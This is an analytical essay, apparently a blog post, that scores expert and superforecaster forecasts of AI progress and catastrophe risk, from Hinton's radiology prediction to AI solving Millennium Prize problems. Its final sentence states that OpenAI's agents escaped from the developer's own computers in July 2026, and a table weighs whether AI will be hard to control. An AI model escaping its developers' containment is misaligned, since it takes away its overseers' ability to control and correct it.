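The superforecasters moved furthest and nearly caught up with the experts. Among individuals, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. They had some reason to raise their expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports, for example, that soon after a survey ended in December 2025, an OpenAI model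 matched the score the median expert had forecast for 2030 on a hard programming test.

The scale measures how much panelists expect AI to matter, not whether they expect its effects to be good. A panelist could choose level 10 because she expects AI to cure every disease or to replace humans. On a separate question, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

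Despite its title, the post gives no earlier figure for when panelists expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), so it doesn't show how far their dates moved. The 2026 question defined AGI as AI that does at least 90% of the economically useful desk work in every mostly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost. Unlike the question about rapid progress, this one asked for a probability, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed.

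The institute summarized the result as "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", but 2050 is a conditional forecast. Panelists gave a date on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100 at all. If there is an 80% chance that it does, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if so, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%. To reach 50% overall, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%. The median expert put it at 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so the overall figure passes 50% in the late 2050s. (This treats the medians as if one person had given all of them, so it is only approximate.)

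Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had complained in February 2026 about another of the institute's summaries. This one, a blog post, called superforecasters the group most "bullish" about AI forecasting, because their median date for AI beating them on ForecastBench, a forecasting test, was 2028, two years before the experts'. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that many of those superforecasters thought such a win would mean little, partly because the test favors subjects with plenty of data, such as weather and sports. The full report included these caveats, but the blog post said only that the significance of a win was "debated". Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but its description of what the post left out is accurate. The superforecasters' date proved too late, since an AI model matched them on the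 test in July 2026.

### The death of a tenth of humanity

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel answered questions about major risks. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, both overall and assuming slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. The slow and rapid scenarios were much like those in the first survey, but this time panelists gave their own probabilities of a catastrophe instead of forecasting other people's votes.

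| Median expert's probability of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely. This is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. The forecasts also don't show that speeding up AI would by itself multiply the risk by five, because panelists may have allowed for a world with rapid progress possibly having weaker regulation or more rivalry between countries.

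Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would be large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into imposing protections.

Experts also disagreed about how much of the total risk of catastrophe comes from AI. The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow-progress scenario, AI's share was about 30%. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in everything else that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share thought the other dangers would remain serious on their own.

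The percentages in the table are probabilities of catastrophe, not extinction. A catastrophe that just met the threshold would kill more than 800 million people and leave over seven billion alive. Extinction within five years would also count, so its probability can't be higher than the figures in the table and is probably much lower. In the 2022 tournament, which used the same 10% threshold, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was less than a fifth. If the same ratios held here, the overall 5% would correspond to an extinction risk of about 1%. This estimate is crude because the ratios are taken from different people four years earlier.

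This question, like the tournament's, leaves out disempowerment, and no such adjustment is possible for it. The 5% therefore doesn't confirm the AI Impacts surveys' median of 5%, which was for extinction or a similarly severe disempowerment.

The Forecasting Research Institute made this kind of comparison itself in September 2026, when its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* contrasted the panel's 0.3% and 2% with a 25% chance of human extinction that it attributed to Dario Amodei. But the Axios article it cites reports his remark about things going "really, really badly", which is a much broader outcome than extinction or the death of a tenth of humanity.

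The same post introduced a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast similar risks. Their median probability of a catastrophe caused by AI was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 were two to three times the experts'. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute takes these forecasts seriously because the best models now forecast about as accurately as superforecasters on its test. But the test can only score questions that have been settled, so its results are as weak a guide to the models' accuracy for 2100 as short-range accuracy was for the tournament's participants.

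### A 62% chance of something smaller

The median expert in the survey gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

The threshold of fifty deaths is lower than the toll of many airliner crashes. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Military systems that use AI came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Several of these could happen without humans losing control of AI. Saeri and colleagues also used $100 billion as a threshold for "catastrophic" harm, so the same loss would have a different name in each survey.

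If such an event happens by 2050, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying these by the 62% chance of the event happening by 2050 gives overall chances of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

The 62% and the 2% for a catastrophe by 2050 are consistent, though they are about thirty times apart. Some panelists reason that a deadly accident could lead governments to act, so a high chance of small disasters is part of the reason to expect no enormous one. Others would see the same accident as evidence that people can't keep these systems under control. The first few such events, and how governments respond, would help show which side is right, possibly decades before anyone can settle the questions about 2100.

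### Long lives and a chance of disaster

The next survey, from June 16 to July 7, 2026, was about benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected US life expectancy, now 79 years, to reach 95 in 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Panelists also expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. They expected rapid progress to raise economic growth in rich countries to 5% a year in 2050, more than double the recent rate. But they expected life satisfaction to stay almost flat in every scenario. Some doubted that the new wealth would be widely shared, and others feared a "crisis in human purpose".

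The panel expects rapid progress to add 16 years to American lives, and also gives it a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. These forecasts are compatible because a median is the middle of the range of outcomes a person considers possible, and a 10% chance of disaster barely changes it. Someone who predicts a life expectancy of 95 in most futures and a catastrophe in one out of ten would still give a median of about 95. Quoting only one of the two forecasts leaves out part of what the panel predicted for the same scenario.

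## Dated forecasts about AI that have come due

Nobody can score the expert panel's forecasts for 2100 yet, but many narrower predictions about AI have come due. Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known one while giving career advice, and others come from the AI Impacts surveys and the panel itself. Some commentators conclude from this record that experts who underestimated AI's progress must also underestimate its dangers, while others conclude that people who exaggerated before are exaggerating again.

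### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told an audience, "People should stop training radiologists now." Joshua Gans, an economist who was there, remembers that Hinton was extraordinarily confident and that nobody on stage with him objected, including Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton.

MRI Questions' *Is the Singularity Near?* has a fuller version of the remark. Hinton called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, then added, "It might be ten years". He gave two deadlines, 2021 and 2026, but most retellings mention only the first. Some also broaden the claim. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he predicted that AI would do everything radiologists can do, but he said only that it would "do better than radiologists", without saying at which tasks.

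Radiologists still have jobs. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 of them in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, or about 5% growth a year, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. That is only one hospital, but the American College of Radiology expects the US supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over the next 30 years. Radiologists' work has changed more than these figures show. Hinton now says AI will make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy", according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

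In May 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Digital Watch reports that at a separate event he said he was off by about a factor of three, which would extend his five-year forecast to about 15 years and make it due around 2031.

The defense is partly fair. The reason he gave in 2016, that a deep learning system would get far more experience than any doctor, makes most sense for reading images. It is hard to settle whether AI was better than doctors at this by 2021 or 2026, because he didn't say which images or by what measure, and staff numbers don't show how well AI reads images.

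Hinton also gave advice, which Gans rightly separates from the prediction. For the advice to be good, AI had to read images better than people, hospitals had to rely on it, and radiologists had to have too little other work to keep the profession busy. Hinton argued only for the first of these conditions. Cheaper readings might also lead doctors to order more scans. A trainee doctor writing in The New Republic calls Hinton's words consequential and recalls that the late 2010s were full of articles about the end of radiology. A medical student who believed them would have avoided a specialty that was still hiring nine years later.

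### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

Researchers made much more careful forecasts in the same year. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do various things, including 32 fairly narrow tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could manage it within a year, whether or not it chose to. The forecasts therefore covered only capability, not whether hospitals or employers would adopt the technology.

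Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the survey's forecasts six and a half years later. He allowed a year for labs to build each system, so he scored the forecasts for the first five and a half years. He estimated that the median answers implied about 9 of the 32 milestones would have happened. He judged that 10 had, but many cases required judgment, so his 90% confidence interval was 7 to 15.

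Levermore first gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.19. Two days later he changed his mind about two milestones, and the corrected score is 0.21 (Levermore, 2023).

A score of 0.21 is slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Someone who knew that 10 of the 32 milestones would happen, but not which ones, could have given each a probability of 10/32, or 31%, and scored 0.31 × 0.69, or about 0.215. The researchers were good at predicting how many milestones would happen, but overall they did only a little better than that person would have. Levermore's method somewhat understated their accuracy, since he rounded most of their probabilities down. They also knew something about the order of events. When he shuffled their forecasts at random among the milestones, the score got much worse, at 0.31.

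Levermore also calculated how the researchers would have scored if all their forecasts had been later or earlier. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected each milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it 1.5 times sooner. Overall, they did not lean towards predicting milestones too early or too late. A second review, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, likewise found it hard to reach any verdict on the totals except "just right".

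Some of the errors cancel out in the totals. AI advanced faster than the researchers expected at writing and coding, and more slowly at games and robotics. They predicted that AI would be able to write a high-school essay in 2026, but it was doing so by 2022. They expected robots to fold laundry by about 2022, but as of early 2023 Asterisk still listed that task as not yet achieved.

The survey's ten-year forecasts came due in 2026, and their scores can depend heavily on how the question was framed. Researchers asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty hit said ten years. Those asked for the probability that it would happen within ten years said 27.5%. The first group's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 whether or not it happened in time, while the second group's is 0.53 if it did and 0.08 if it didn't.

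### A Millennium Prize problem

Less time has passed since the later surveys. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about 39 tasks, and the combined forecast gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do several of them by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch, fine-tuning a large language model without help, and writing a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's. Coding agents could do the first two by late 2026. The third is harder to judge because it depends on the listener. So far these forecasts look reasonable or slightly too slow.

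The 2016 survey's combined forecast also gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2025. It didn't arrive by then, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.01. The survey's other forecasts of high-level machine intelligence, and those from the 2022 and 2023 surveys, are for dates that haven't passed yet.

The researchers were most wrong about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 of them, and their median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. (The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each.) Todd (2026) reports this figure in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

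AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems 21 months after the survey. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that smooth solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity, a point where the solution blows up, in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) notes that the question had been open for roughly 90 years. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the company used about 10,000 AI agents and checked the result in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

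On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the Lean proof is 17 million lines long and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

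A median of 2054 means that the middle respondent thought there was an even chance of a solution by that year. Some of that chance, though not much, must have fallen in the first few years, so the researchers hadn't ruled out 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. If this one did, AI researchers as a whole expected a date later than 2054.

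### The panel's 60 percent

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered a similar question in 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2040. The experts also gave probabilities for earlier dates, and a proof came in September 2026, before all of those dates. The 60% forecast was on the right side of 50%, but it looks like a success only when quoted without the forecasts for the earlier dates.

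| Deadline | Median expert's probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 2030 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 2040 | 60% | 0.16 |

The three scores aren't independent, because one proof settled all of them. But the scores do show that the experts misjudged speed. The experts thought AI would probably succeed, but expected it to take much longer.

Experts also disagreed widely with each other. A quarter of them gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Experts, superforecasters and the public made similar forecasts on the whole, so knowing about AI doesn't seem to have helped much.

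The panel's wording also avoids a dispute about credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge for nearly a year on closely related problems, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before it was public, but that it can't rule out that anonymized data from their sessions helped improve its models. A question about AI solving a problem entirely by itself might therefore be hard to settle, while one worded "solve or substantially assist" is easy to settle.

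OpenAI's researchers were surprised too. The company began running its model on all six remaining problems on September 1, a week before the announcement. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, one of the researchers.

In March 2025, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt posted a thread mocking inflated predictions about AI. The thread led to a bet over whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, with Litt betting that it could not. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that he had conceded.

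Other pessimistic forecasts did very well by the usual score. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question by clearthis and Caracoa on the forecasting site Metaculus, had a deadline of July 2025. The median forecast from 73 forecasters was 1%. No AI had solved one by then, so the forecast scored 0.0001, which is almost perfect. Fourteen months later, an AI system did solve one. A good score on an early deadline is very weak evidence about what will happen after it.

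### Todd's eighteen months

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored a wider set of forecasts in October 2026, including his own. He concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress since early 2025. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies expected it to be slightly faster than it was, and Todd thought readers should have expected what these leaders promised in six months to take six to eighteen months.

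| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, the mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
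| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd, a member of the panel, had been more optimistic about AI's progress than most of the others, so the typical panelist missed by more than he did on the two tests. He gave only a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. His revenue forecast, by contrast, may have been too high, with a median of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

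He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress sped up in 2024, and he wasn't sure whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread what small gains on a test mean. Suppose a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects two more points every six months will predict 12% after another two years. If the score keeps doubling instead, it reaches 64%.

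The first mistake affected many forecasts, so the table contains fewer separate failures than rows. Most of the forecasts depend on one question, whether the faster trend would continue. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss and graded his own work, though not leniently.

Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from the research group Epoch AI, covers a survey that asked people to forecast AI test results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60%, and AI scored 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Most of these medians were good, and the clearest errors again underestimated progress.

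These respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, while most panelists expected less than Todd's 32% for a full year later. The two groups may have had slightly different test rules in mind, but a good forecast was possible at the time and most of the panel didn't make one.

A few forecasters expected faster progress than has occurred. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised the figure to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70–90%. At 75%, a development that the scenario placed a year away would take 16 months.

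That error is small compared with the error in the researchers' forecast of 2054, and Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts he looked at. The scenario even underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, predicting $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But its most important prediction, the jump to superintelligence, hasn't come due. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's original pace, the jump would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for any slowdown in the growth of computing power.

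### Longer ranges

There is good evidence of forecasting skill over about a year, but the catastrophe forecasts look much further ahead than eighteen months. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a result from a geopolitical tournament in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. A 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about a million settled questions on four forecasting platforms, with ranges from hours to years. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts of human extinction may be biased too, since the subject is so consequential.

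There is less evidence about forecasts that look more than a few years ahead. Philip Tetlock, who developed the idea of superforecasters, studied some with Christopher Karvetski and colleagues in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes, where specialists had no advantage at short range.

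This is mildly encouraging for long-range forecasting in general, but less so for AI, because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly and AI changes quickly. The Millennium question is the closest thing here to a test of whether expertise helps. Experts and the public gave similar answers to it, and both expected far slower progress than occurred.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, is the usual source on AI timelines. They looked at 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that people most often put it 15 to 25 years away, which is close enough to be exciting but far enough that few people will remember the forecast. They also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from past failures. AI Impacts later traced another of their conclusions, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable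 from those of non-experts, to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Writers still repeat that conclusion, but it shouldn't be used as evidence that experts know nothing.

The date that researchers forecast was 45 years away in the 2016 survey, 38 in the 2022 survey and 24 in the 2023 survey, which gave 2047. The 2023 figure seems to fit the pattern of "always twenty years away", but if researchers were repeating the same number, the distance would have stayed the same. If they had kept a fixed date in mind, it would have shrunk by seven years between 2016 and 2023. It shrank by 21, so most of the change came from researchers revising their views.

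### Capability and adoption

Hinton expected too much of AI, while the mathematics forecasters expected too little. A proof doesn't depend on customers, licenses or insurance, so a forecast that AI will produce one comes true as soon as a model can do it, and a computer can check the proof within a day. A radiologist's job changes only when hospitals, regulators and patients change too. Forecasters have recently underestimated how quickly AI would gain new capabilities, but Hinton's advice about radiologists went wrong mainly because he treated a capability as if it were a change in employment.

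Some forecasts about adoption were too low, though. AI was helping with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4%, and revenue grew faster than superforecasters predicted. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no big change in GDP or employment by now.

Forecasters have made smaller errors about AI's use and economic effects than about its technical capabilities. Their predictions of when AI would solve an open problem in mathematics were off by decades, but they predicted the use of AI at work to within two percentage points and were about right on employment. This pattern could change, because the economic effects may come later. Murphy and colleagues report that experts expect AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, roughly four times the level when they were surveyed. The Forecasting Research Institute also has open tournament questions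 on labor-force participation and software's share of GDP, and the results will measure adoption better than any benchmark.

### From "too slow" to "too little worried"

Researchers' errors in forecasting AI progress do not by themselves show that their median estimate of 5% for extinction or a similarly severe disempowerment is also too low. AI Impacts' general question had no deadline, so a researcher who expected high-level machine intelligence in 2060 would already have included its danger in the estimate. If it comes in 2035 instead, the danger arrives sooner but is not necessarily larger.

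Faster progress would raise the total risk if it left people less time to prepare. The expert panel seems to believe this, since its median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was 5% overall and 10% if progress to 2030 is rapid. A panelist with those views who became certain of rapid progress should move from 5% to 10%, which is a serious increase but still far below the estimates of people such as Yudkowsky.

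Evidence about speed also can't tell a dangerous fast future from a safe one. Suppose someone considers three possibilities and then sees AI make the kind of progress it made in 2026:

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of such progress | Probability after | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances slowly | 60% | 10% | 23% | 2% |
| AI advances fast and is hard to control | 10% | 50% | 19% | 40% |
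| AI advances fast and is easy to control | 30% | 50% | 58% | 2% |

Her overall estimate of the risk rises from 5.8% to 9.3% because slow progress now looks unlikely. But she still thinks control is three times as likely to be easy as hard, and only evidence about control could change that.

Company leaders, who judged the pace best, have also warned of extinction. They had an advantage in judging the pace because they know what their companies are about to release, but that advantage doesn't extend to predictions about 2100. The 2022 tournament allowed a direct comparison between forecasters' accuracy on settled questions and their concern about the long run, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

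The record is more useful for examining the reasons behind each low estimate. Some skeptics in the tournament doubted that bigger models would lead to general intelligence. Anyone who gave a low estimate mainly because of that doubt should now raise it. Others thought that even a very capable AI would have no reason to hunt down the last few thousand people. A proof about fluids is no reason for them to change their minds.

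### From past hype to false alarm

Bolt (2026) makes the opposite argument, using Hinton's mistaken radiology forecast against AI doomerism in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, a commentary on the conservative website Townhall. Others use the failed predictions of the 1950s to 1970s in the same way.

Hinton's radiology forecast is a good reason to distrust his dates, and especially the claims he is certain about. But he is far from certain about extinction. He usually puts the chance at 10–20%, and has called such estimates wild guesses. If his timing is off by a factor of three, as he says it was for radiology, a danger he expects within 30 years might take 90. That would matter a great deal for policy, but the danger could still be real. The failure of the 2016 forecast, which Hinton called "completely obvious", is also a reason to discount Yann LeCun's claim that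 a sudden takeoff is "utterly impossible".

The failure of earlier AI hype has also become a poor reason to dismiss new forecasts of progress. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made a forecast about AI and mathematics that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". According to Todd, Schmidt was one of the few people who saw the breakthroughs coming.

The skeptics have one good point, that changes in the world tend to lag behind changes in the laboratory. How far that lag protects people depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If it required governments and companies to put AI in charge of essential systems, the delays that kept radiologists employed would also give people more time. Those delays would protect people much less from an AI that escaped from a developer's own computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 before any customer had used them.
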